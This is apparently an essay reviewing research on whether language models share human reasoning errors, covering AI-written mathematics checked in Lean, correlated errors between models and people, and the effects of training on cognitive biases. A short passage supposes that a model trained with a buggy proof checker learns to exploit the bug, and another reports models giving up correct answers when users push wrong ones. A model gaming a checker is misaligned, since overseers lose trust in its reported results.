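Models have meanwhile started working on unsolved problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) responded in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems". They are mathematicians who translate proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

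OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by AI. About 42% of their main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within days because of a mistake, and corrected others whose faults invalidated their conclusions. The mistake in the three was a sign error, and none of them had a Lean proof, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog. People often make sign errors, but such a common mistake is weak evidence about whether the model reasons as they do. The three withdrawals also don't establish an error rate, because nobody has checked all the other manuscripts.

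Announced successes have a similar problem, since companies seldom announce their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 for each problem, and required a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. These failures aren't false statements, though, because a system whose proof fails the check hasn't misled anybody.

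The most striking result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and that he credits Claude with the crucial steps. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

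The day after the release, the communities behind Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, jointly declared the proof correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves that statement and not some other.
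4. Several independent proof checkers accepted the proof.

This is the guess-and-check method that Turing's remark about formal proofs suggests. Any mistakes Claude made during the search don't affect the theorem, so we can learn almost nothing from this case about how often Claude makes mistakes without a checker.

Even in mathematics, a checker covers only what people ask it to check. OpenAI published a Lean proof with its paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the paper do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but nobody had checked the paper's written argument, so the Lean proof was not a reason to trust it.

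Checkers can also have bugs. If a bug let a false proof through, training would reward the model as if the proof were true, and the model might learn to exploit the bug. Lean has had at least one bug of this type. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that mathematicians reduce the risk by running several versions of the checker written in different programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. A model that learned to exploit a checker would have a fault that it did not copy from human writing.

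### Beyond checkable answers

Outside mathematics and programming, reliable checkers are scarce. If a thousand people are asked whether it is wrong to break a promise for the greater good, their most common answer may be mistaken, and there is no answer key to train on. Averaging and training with a checker are therefore both weakest where people share an error that nobody can prove is one. Omission bias, if it is an error, is an example. Averaging would preserve it because most people have it, and building a checker to penalize it would require first taking a side in moral philosophy.

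The methods might still help if a model that learns to reason well in mathematics also reasons better elsewhere, and there is evidence that it does. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning that needs a reference answer but no program to check the model's answer against it. The model earns more reward when its reasoning makes the reference answer more probable. This allows training on subjects where a correct answer can take many forms. When the researchers removed all the mathematics from the training set, the model still improved on both mathematics and general tests, so something it learned from the other subjects evidently helped with mathematics.

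Evidence on transfer in the other direction is mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 reasoning models that did very well in mathematics. Some had also improved at other reasoning and at ordinary tasks such as following instructions, but others had not improved or had become worse.

Those models differed in many ways, which makes the cause hard to identify. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but didn't produce a general gain. When they instead trained the models to copy worked solutions, Gemma got worse at every task they tested outside mathematics. Qwen also got worse in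 many areas, though it did better on one hard science test than the versions trained by reinforcement.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simplified mathematical model of training. In this model, reinforcement strengthens the strategies that worked on the practice problems, and the AI system answers a new question with the strategies that worked on the most similar problems. Training improves the system's performance if one of these strategies suits the new question, but worsens it if none does, because the useful strategies have become less likely. For instance, treating every word of a question as an exact logical condition helps with the problem about Mary's ace, but gives the wrong result when somebody says that you may have cake or fruit. The reasoning models that Ozeki and colleagues tested made this kind of mistake, though their study does not show that training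 on mathematics caused it.

These transfer studies measure accuracy and don't report whether the remaining errors are human-like, so tests of reasoning models on the classic biases are more direct evidence on that question. Most tests in the transfer studies also have answer keys, which makes them a poor guide to how models handle contested questions. A model trained on mathematics might learn to check each step of an argument in other subjects too, and plans to use AI for philosophy depend partly on this. It might also learn to expect that every question has one correct answer that can be found with enough work, since that was true of all the problems it practised on.

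## Whether models and people get the same questions wrong

Researchers can test whether models pick up human errors by giving people and models the same questions and comparing their answers to each one. If models do pick up human errors, they should tend to miss the questions that people miss. If they make different kinds of errors, the questions people find hard should be little help in predicting which ones a model will get wrong.

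A model and a person can miss the same question without making the same mistake, and error consistency does not distinguish shared mistakes from different ones. A question with two options has only one wrong answer, so everyone who misses it gives that answer, whatever their reasons. A matching wrong answer is therefore better evidence of a shared mistake when more wrong answers are possible.

### Choosing the better explanation

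In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) compared eight models with 120 people on 160 questions. Each question gives the beginning and end of a short story and asks which of two events better explains what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The options are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone started ringing during a performance, and the second is correct according to the answer key.

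Models and people evidently had trouble with many of the same questions. People were right 82.5% of the time on the questions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% of the time on the ones it missed, compared with 78.8% overall. After a correction for question length, the share of the eight models that got a question right had a correlation of 0.668 with the share of people who did.

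These averages imply that R1 missed only about 17 questions. People were likely to struggle with those questions too, but the averages also imply that about three-quarters of people's wrong answers were to questions R1 got right.

An accuracy of 47.8% is also close to what people would get by tossing a coin. If a bias had drawn both R1 and most people to the same wrong answers, people's accuracy on these questions should have been well below 50%. The average may include a few questions like that, balanced by others that people found easy. But we would also expect an even split if the right answer was doubtful. For example, if Alec had jumped up in front of everyone, his colleagues might have had to pass that off as part of the act too. The way the question set was built may have added to such doubts. People turned a good explanation into a bad one by changing it as little as possible, and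 an older language model, BERT, was then used to select the pairs that were hardest to tell apart.

Arthur also found that the reasoning models wrote more before answering questions that took people longer, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.55. The form of these questions doesn't show how hard they are, so the models can't simply have learned to write more when a question looks difficult. However, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20, which was not statistically significantly different from R1's. Arthur concludes that models and people may face similar constraints, but does not claim they use the same mechanism.

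### One changed word

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, argue that people and models share a reasoning mechanism. They tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday situations in which changing one word can change the right answer. For example, soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? People and models nearly always answer "warmer". If the soup is on the table instead, the answer scored as correct is "colder", but both often still answer "warmer".

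People were right 71% of the time. The model that matched them best was Gemma-4-12b, a small Google model that was right 61% of the time. The researchers asked about 11 types of situation in two ways, giving the cause and asking for the outcome or the reverse. Across these 22 combinations, Gemma's performance correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89. The match on individual questions within a combination was moderate.

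Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human errors. A second group of 70 people got another try, later in the session, at the questions they had missed. Someone who had missed a question the first time was more likely to miss it again, by a factor of about 3.8, and some people defended their wrong answers.

Details that should make no difference also changed people's answers. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said this about stew in the same situation. Gemma was even more sensitive to such substitutions, and its pattern of success and failure correlated with people's at 0.40.

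Studdiford and Lupyan call this pattern matching. On their account, the whole scene brings an answer to mind, including what we know about stew and stoves, and we don't work the answer out from a general model of what heats what. They tested this inside the models by examining attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another:

1. They changed the relation in a question, for example from "the painting is north of Ali" to "the painting is south of Ali". This should change the answer.
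2. They separately changed only the content, for example from a painting to a mountain. This should not change the answer.
3. While the model read the original question, they replaced one head's activity with its activity on a changed version, and measured how far the answer shifted. This showed which heads responded mainly to relations and which mainly to content.
4. They switched off heads of each type and measured how well the model's answers still matched people's.

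Across 15 models, switching off the content-sensitive attention heads reduced the models' match with people more than switching off the relation-sensitive heads or randomly chosen ones. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because the models match patterns, and that people's everyday reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching.

The experiment supports the conclusion about models, although switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced their accuracy more, so some of the lost resemblance to people may come from general damage. The conclusion about people rests only on their answers, because the same experiment can't be done on them. Studdiford and Lupyan themselves point out that inconsistent answers don't necessarily imply pattern matching.

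People may also have a good reason for their answer about the stew. Speakers don't usually mention a stove without a reason, and somebody who turns one on with a pot of stew nearby is probably about to heat it, whereas coffee on a table is more likely to be a cup that somebody is drinking. When more than 99% of people give the "wrong" answer, they may be reading the question differently from the way the answer key assumes, as some theorists say of "if" in Wason's puzzle. A model could learn the same conventions from human text. Its answers would then match people's because both had learned what speakers usually mean, not because they shared a fault in reasoning.

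The strongest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%. They resembled people less than weaker models did because they avoided many of the mistakes people made, at least by this answer key.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) used questions with more wrong options. They collected 3,202 four-option school questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities, each answered by at least 50 students, and tested ten open models from the Qwen and Llama families. When a model answered with a wrong letter from A to D, it picked the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time. A model that picked wrong options at random would do so a third of the time.

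The largest model had a somewhat larger share of errors that matched the most common student error than the smallest Qwen model did, but it made far fewer errors overall. The smallest made 1,781 errors, of which about 919 (51.6%) matched. The largest made 435, of which about 258 (59.3%) matched.

One-third may be too low a baseline, because test writers often include one wrong option that hardly anybody finds plausible. If a model can rule that option out and guesses among the rest, half of its wrong answers will match the students' most common one, even if it shares none of their misconceptions. The models chose the students' least common wrong option in only 12% to 19% of their errors, so they probably ruled it out fairly often.

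We would also need to know how often students match each other. Liu and colleagues illustrate their scoring with a question on which 30% of students choose one wrong answer, 20% another and 15% the third. Of the students who miss that question, 46% (30/65) choose the most common wrong answer. A model that chose the most common wrong answer in more than 50% of its errors could therefore be doing so more often than a typical student, much as a low temperature makes a model give the majority's answer more often.

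The match was weaker when the models could not compare the options. In another version of the test, the researchers showed a model only the question, measured the probability it assigned to the wording of each option, and counted the most probable option as its answer. Between 39% and 44% of its errors then matched the students' most common error. We might expect a closer match if the models had firmly learned the students' misconceptions, though the probability of one exact wording is a crude measure of what a model would answer in its own words.

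Open-ended puzzles avoid some of these problems. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. With ten colours, there are a billion ways to fill in even a three-by-three grid, so two people are unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) searched for the rules behind wrong answers to these puzzles. A language model proposed small changes to a program that solves the puzzle correctly, and the researchers kept a changed program only if it exactly reproduced a wrong grid from a person or a model. Of the wrong answers they considered, the method reproduced about half of those from people and about half of those from reasoning models.

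In one puzzle, some people's answers matched a rule that selects the rightmost object, but the correct rule selects the least common one. The two rules agree on the first two examples but not on the third. About 21% of the human errors that the method reproduced came from rules that fit only some of the examples. The rules behind human errors also tended to be too simple. On one set of puzzles, the programs for these rules were 19% shorter than the correct programs, while those the same method produced from correct answers were 5% shorter.

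LeGris and colleagues report that reasoning models also oversimplify and settle for rules that explain only some of the examples. But a model could make the same types of error as people without giving the same wrong answer to the same puzzle. The search starts from the correct program, so it can find only errors a few changes away from it. The half it could not reproduce may include stranger ones. The researchers also acknowledge that reproducing an answer with a program does not show how anyone arrived at the rule.

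### Models that agree with each other

Models often make the same mistakes as other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. For 349 models on another set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

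Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more than others. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different makers and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

A model is a poor check on another model that makes the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers to grade weaker models, the weaker models got credit for mistakes they shared with the grader.

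Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, looked at errors that models make confidently, meaning that they give the same wrong answer on most attempts. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In a small exploratory test, Ding compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 questions:

| Claude model | Questions both it and GPT-4.1 missed | Same wrong option | Share | Share expected by chance |
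|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The chance figures allow for each model's preferences among the letters. The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Each comparison has only 12 to 15 shared errors, so one or two different answers would change the percentages a lot. The comparisons also overlap because they all involve GPT-4.1 and the same questions.

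Models' preferences for certain answer letters are a problem in such tests. In a separate experiment, Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the sample was too small to be certain of the drop. Both GPT models tested with shuffled options chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was there. Two models that avoid D will agree more often when they are wrong, and there is no reason to expect people to avoid D too.

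Neither study included people, so neither can show whether people make the same errors the models share. Models can share errors that people don't make, such as miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

### Other reasons why errors coincide

Some questions may be hard for any reasoner, because they need many steps or an obscure fact, and this alone can make two systems miss the same questions. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 questions are easy and 100 are hard. Two systems each miss 2% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. Each makes 68 errors on average. If all the questions were equally hard, the two systems would share about 5 errors by chance, but here they share about 25. Their error consistency, kappa, is about 0.33.

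Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, compared two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on finance questions. In 159 cases, both models were wrong and gave largely the same answer each time the question changed in some minor way. Independent errors would have produced about 45 such cases, but that estimate doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. The researchers also altered each question in up to ten ways and counted each type of alteration as a separate case, so one difficult question could produce several of the 159.

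Difficulty probably explains part of the overlap with people too. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of students' order of difficulty for exam questions, even when the questions are easier for the models overall, though how much they preserve varies widely between tests. The paper cites a study of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam, in which ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty. However, difficulty alone does not explain why two test-takers would choose the same wrong option, unless that option is more plausible than the other wrong ones.

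Errors can also coincide because the answer key is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key. Those questions could account for a third of the apparent errors of a strong model that makes 60, but at most 7% of those of a weak model that makes 300. Other strong models and people who know the subject will give the same correct answers to those 20 questions, and those answers will all be marked wrong. This could partly explain why more accurate models agree more often on "wrong" answers.

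Some questions in these tests may be faulty. All four models that Ding compared missed the same six of the 46 GPQA questions, and on one of these they all answered D where the answer key has B. Ding thinks a minority of the questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. On the ARC puzzles, 1.7% of the human errors that LeGris and colleagues reproduced came from rules that fit every example. Those answers are arguably as good as the official ones, but they are too rare to explain most of the errors.

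Finally, different models learn from much of the same text, so several can pick up a misconception that is common on the web and make the same mistake as many people. Arthur argues that models had not simply memorised the answers to the story questions, because they would then have made very few errors. This is a fair argument, but the models could still have memorised mistakes. A model that learned a mistake this way would be repeating an error that came from people, but it need not have reasoned as people do.

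### How to tell the explanations apart

None of these studies tests all of the explanations. An experiment could do so by changing the possible causes one at a time:

| If errors coincide because of | we should expect the overlap to |
|---|---|
| general difficulty | be just as large on equally complex questions that contain no trap |
| faulty questions | disappear when experts who have not seen the key remove the questions they dispute |
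| mistakes in the training text | shrink when a model trains on text without those mistakes |
| a shared way of reasoning | survive the experts' check and respond to the same changes in people and models |

Changing one card in the problem about Mary's ace can help show whether a system falls for the trap or finds such problems hard in general. The trap is that Sally's king matches one of the two situations in the first premise. If Sally has a ten instead, the logic is nearly the same, but the ten matches neither situation. A system that finds such problems hard in general should do badly on both versions, while one that reasons as the erotetic theory describes should wrongly conclude that Mary has an ace much more often when Sally has a king. Researchers would need many new pairs of this kind, and should let people and models write their own answers so that the order of the options can't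 affect the results.

Researchers would also need to measure how well people agree with one another. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this while testing 50 models on 258 cognitive science experiments. On the text experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while one half of the human participants accounted for about 93% of the variation in the other half's answers, after a correction for sample size. The researchers also repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new people, whose answers matched the original ones better than those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did (84% against 62%).

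To check whether models recognised the experiments, Wu and colleagues asked them to name the papers the experiments came from. Gemini named 29 of 175 papers correctly, but its answers were not significantly closer to people's on the experiments whose paper titles it recalled better. Most of the questions had no right answer, and only 11 of the 258 experiments reported accuracy, so the study is more useful as an example of method than as evidence about errors.

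To find out whether human text causes an error, researchers would have to change the text. They could train two small models that differ only in whether their training text includes people making a particular mistake, such as turning over the 3 in Wason's puzzle. If only the model trained on the mistake makes it, imitation is the likely cause. If both make it, the cause might be the architecture, or the models might have learned the fallacy from correct human reasoning, as Koralus and Wang-Maścianica propose. A third model, trained only on valid arguments that a logic program generated, would help to decide between these two explanations. If it also made the mistake, human reasoning could not be the source.

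If models and people reason in the same way, having more time to think should also change their errors in similar ways. LeGris and colleagues report that the amount of reasoning a model does predicts how far it oversimplifies the ARC puzzles. To test this in people, researchers could give some of them a strict time limit on the same puzzles and check whether their errors change in the same way.

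## Whether later training and longer reasoning weaken human-like biases

Pretraining a large model twice, with and without a particular human error in the text, would be expensive. Varying the later stages of training is much cheaper, and Itay Itzhak of the Technion in Israel has led two studies that do this. They matter because the chances of removing a bias may depend on which stage of training produced it.

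### Biases before and after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three biases, including the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

They also tested for the certainty effect. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, yet prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. The second choice differs only in that both chances are four times as high, which should not reverse anyone's preference under the standard theory of rational choice.

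The decoy effect is a bias in how shoppers choose between products. Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Adding a third phone at $400 with a rating of 50 shouldn't affect the choice between the first two, because it costs more than the second phone and is worse. But people who see the third phone tend to choose the second more often.

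The bias score is the share of answers that choose a target option when the trigger is present, minus the share without the trigger. If a model picks the second phone 90% of the time with the decoy and 70% without it, the score is 0.20. A negative score means that the trigger pushed the model the opposite way from people. The clearest results were:

| | GPT-3, base | GPT-3, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned | Mistral, base | Mistral, tuned |
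|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The tuned GPT-3 model had also been trained on human ratings. Results for the decoy effect were less consistent, and one decoy made the tuned T5 model less likely to choose the target.

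A base model can score 0 without choosing well, for example by answering at random or always picking the first option, because the trigger cannot change an answer that doesn't depend on the question. The base models tended to respond with more questions, so the researchers had to compare the probabilities the models gave to a list of possible answers. Instruction tuning may therefore have created the biases, or it may only have made the models' answers depend on the question enough for biases to appear.

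### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate these two possibilities. They took two base models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which have about 7 and 11 billion adjustable numbers. Each has its own set of instruction examples. OLMo's set, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, while T5's set, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks with single questions and answers. The researchers trained each model on each set:

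| | Tulu-2 examples | Flan examples |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | original pairing | swapped |
| T5 | swapped | original pairing |

If biases come from the instruction examples, the models in each column should have similar biases, and if they come from pretraining, the models in each row should.

Chance also affects training, for example through the order of the examples. The researchers therefore trained each combination three times, giving 12 models, and used a different random seed (the starting point for a computer's random choices) each time. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another, so a difference between two individual models may be due to chance.

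They then measured 32 biases in each model. The tests for 30 of them came from a large set by Malberg and colleagues, in which each question has a neutral version and a version with a trigger. One of these biases is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number just mentioned. In both versions of the anchoring question, the model has to say how much of a budget to allocate to some purpose, but in the trigger version it first has to say whether it intends to allocate more than 74%.

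Each model's 32 scores thus define a point in 32-dimensional space, where models with similar biases are close together. Models with the same pretraining were on average about 11% closer than models with different pretraining (1.183 against 1.327). Models with the same instruction examples were only about 4% closer than models with different ones (1.235 against 1.282).

The silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, gave the same ranking. On its scale of −1 to 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The researchers also had a program sort the models into two groups using their scores on individual scenarios, without any labels. The resulting groups matched the split by pretraining with only two exceptions. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

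Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that instruction tuning makes smaller adjustments. Their conclusion also explains the 2023 results fairly well. On valid arguments, both base models had belief-bias scores near zero, but tuning on their own examples moved OLMo to −0.32 and T5 to 0.50. Most of the swapped models kept the direction of their base model, so tuning seems to have brought out tendencies the base models already had.

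The comparison between the two stages is convincing for these models, though a silhouette score of 0.104 still means the groups are very loose. It is unclear which aspect of pretraining mattered. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training text, and the experiment did not vary these separately. The biases could therefore come from human writing or from the design of the network.

The later training was also light by current standards. It used about 350,000 examples, adjusted only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, and included no reinforcement learning. A 2026 model that spent much longer in the later stages might keep less of what it learned in pretraining.

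### Trying to remove biases from inside a model

If a bias corresponds to an identifiable pattern in a model's internal activity, developers might be able to remove the bias without retraining the model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, looked for such patterns in a Llama and a Qwen model with about 70 billion parameters each. They grouped biases into four families, including judgement biases such as anchoring and response biases such as choosing whichever option comes first.

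They first tried plain instructions on these two models and GPT-4o-mini. All three chose the first option on opinion questions in 77% to 79% of cases, against about 37% expected by chance. An instruction against this bias made their choices much less dependent on position. A similar instruction about judgement biases slightly lowered accuracy.

To study the open models' internal activity, the researchers put one of two pieces of advice before each question, describing a mental shortcut as either reliable or unreliable. A simple classifier could then tell from that activity which advice the model had received, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. The researchers had abandoned an earlier design, in which only one of the two prompts contained advice, because the classifier was merely detecting whether advice was present. The new design has a milder version of this problem, because a classifier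 can learn to recognise "reliable" and "unreliable" without detecting whether the model is making a biased judgement.

Huang and colleagues then calculated the average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt and subtracted a multiple of it while the model answered other questions. The share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. However, subtracting random patterns also reduced bias, and the learned patterns did only 1.6% better. A pattern learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the others. Subtracting the pattern for judgement biases also lowered Qwen's scores on tests of general ability by 19 percentage points, although Llama's scores fell very little. These results suggest that much of the effect came from disturbing the models' activity in general, and that the researchers had not isolated particular biases.

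### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

Human-like errors on puzzles such as the bat-and-ball problem disappeared early, with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, found the same change on questions that contain a false assumption people tend to overlook. A well-known example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", since in the story it was Noah.

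On harder problems, accuracy and human-like error can increase together. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compared 139 people with four sizes of Google's PaLM 2. The models were base models prompted to think step by step. On the 27 types of syllogism that have a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time, and the best model about 75% of the time. The models had trouble with some, but not all, of the syllogisms that people find difficult.

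One syllogism starts from the premises that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists. Most people wrongly conclude that no artists are chemists, but an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The valid conclusion is that some chemists, namely the bakers, are not artists, and only 3% of people's answers gave it. The models made the same mistake, and the larger ones were somewhat more prone to such fallacies than the smaller ones. Richardson and colleagues later found a similar trend in the share of errors that the erotetic theory predicts.

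In the other 37 types of syllogism, the correct answer is that nothing follows about the two things in question, but the models almost never gave that answer. People make this mistake too, but less often. A model that is right 75% of the time on the first 27 types and never on the other 37 is right about 32% of the time overall.

These PaLM 2 base models clearly showed human-like fallacies, whereas the base models in *Instructed to Bias* had belief-bias scores near zero. This is most likely because PaLM 2 was more capable and could write out its reasoning, so its answers depended on the content of the problem. If so, human-like fallacies can arise in pretraining even when a simple test does not detect them.

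By June 2026, the classic tests were no longer informative. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, mention that the latest commercial models no longer make the bias-related errors that earlier studies reported on these tests. But the problems are famous, so the models may have learned the answers. To test this, the researchers changed the stories in several well-known probability puzzles while keeping the mathematics the same. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. The true effect of familiarity may be larger, because some of the stronger models still recognised the original puzzles.

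One of their altered puzzles shows how memory can cause an error. The original is the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is behind one of three doors and animals are behind the other two. You pick a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal an animal. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times out of three, though most people think it makes no difference.

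In the altered version, the other two doors hide sheep, and you want one particular sheep, whose owner will pay a great deal for it. The host cannot tell the sheep apart and opens a door at random from those you did not pick that hide a sheep. You see that it is the ordinary sheep. Imagine 600 such games:

- In 200 games, you first picked the valuable sheep. The host always reveals the ordinary one.
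- In 200 games, you picked the ordinary sheep. The host always reveals the valuable one, so these games don't match what you saw.
- In 200 games, you picked the car. The host reveals the ordinary sheep in about 100 of them.

Of the 300 games in which you see the ordinary sheep, the valuable one is behind your first door in 200, so staying with that door is the better choice. Several models answered that switching was better. People usually make a different mistake on the original puzzle. The models' error looks like that of someone who remembers the famous answer but has not checked that it applies.

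Avena and colleagues also tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 50 textbook probability exercises and 20 counterintuitive ones. The models averaged 96% accuracy on the textbook exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive ones, where ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest at 84%. Reasoning helped much more on the counterintuitive exercises than on the textbook ones. The researchers say that models have inherited flawed ways of reasoning from their training data, but low accuracy alone does not show that the models made the same errors people make.

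They also added a user's opinion to the question to test how models respond to people's intuitive answers. When the user merely stated the wrong answer people tend to give, accuracy fell by 11% relative to its earlier level. It fell by 34% when the user presented a wrong answer with an argument written by another model, and step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. So a model that avoids an error on its own may still accept it from a user.

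Memorized answers do not explain all of the models' improvement on the classic experiments. In a 2024 article in *Communications Psychology*, Yax, Anlló and Palminteri wrote new variants of these experiments and gave them to people and models. Most of the models made human-like errors, but the most recent ones made almost none. These models had not seen the new variants, so they must have learned something more general than the original answers, though perhaps only how to solve puzzles that closely resemble the originals.

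### Giving a model more time to think

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and attribute many biases to the fast kind. If the steps a reasoning model writes out work like slow thinking, writing more of them should reduce bias. In October 2026, Kraishan tested this prediction in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*.

The study used 30 short scenarios about business decisions from the tests by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. Each scenario has a neutral version and a version with a trigger, and the model answers on a scale of 7 or 11 points. There were seven models from four families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen), so that each reasoning model had a counterpart that did not reason. For GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with its reasoning switched off. Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens on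 the reasoning and asked each question ten times, for 12,350 answers in total. The score for a scenario was:

score = (average answer with trigger − average answer without) / (number of points − 1)

The score is positive if the answers moved in the direction the bias predicts for people. For example, if an anchor raises the average answer on an 11-point scale from 5 to 6.6, the score is 1.6/10 = 0.16.

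The limits turned out to be a poor guide to how much the models reasoned. These are the average numbers of reasoning tokens they used:

| | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within the token limits and left most of the allowance unused. For GPT-5.1, the service that relayed the requests converted every limit above zero to the same setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded their limits. Kraishan therefore compared the scores with the number of tokens the models used, and excluded the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 at a limit of zero.

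Reasoning did not reliably help. In all four families, the absolute value of the score was slightly larger for the reasoning model than for its counterpart. The average difference was 0.031 (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074), so it could easily be due to chance. No model's scores shrank reliably as it used more tokens. The interval makes a large average benefit unlikely, but the study did not test much longer reasoning, since no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any question.

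The direction of the scores was more surprising:

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | move estimates towards a number just mentioned | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Availability | overrate what comes easily to mind | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | keep investing in a failing project | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation | favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
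| Framing | choose differently when gains become losses in the wording | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |

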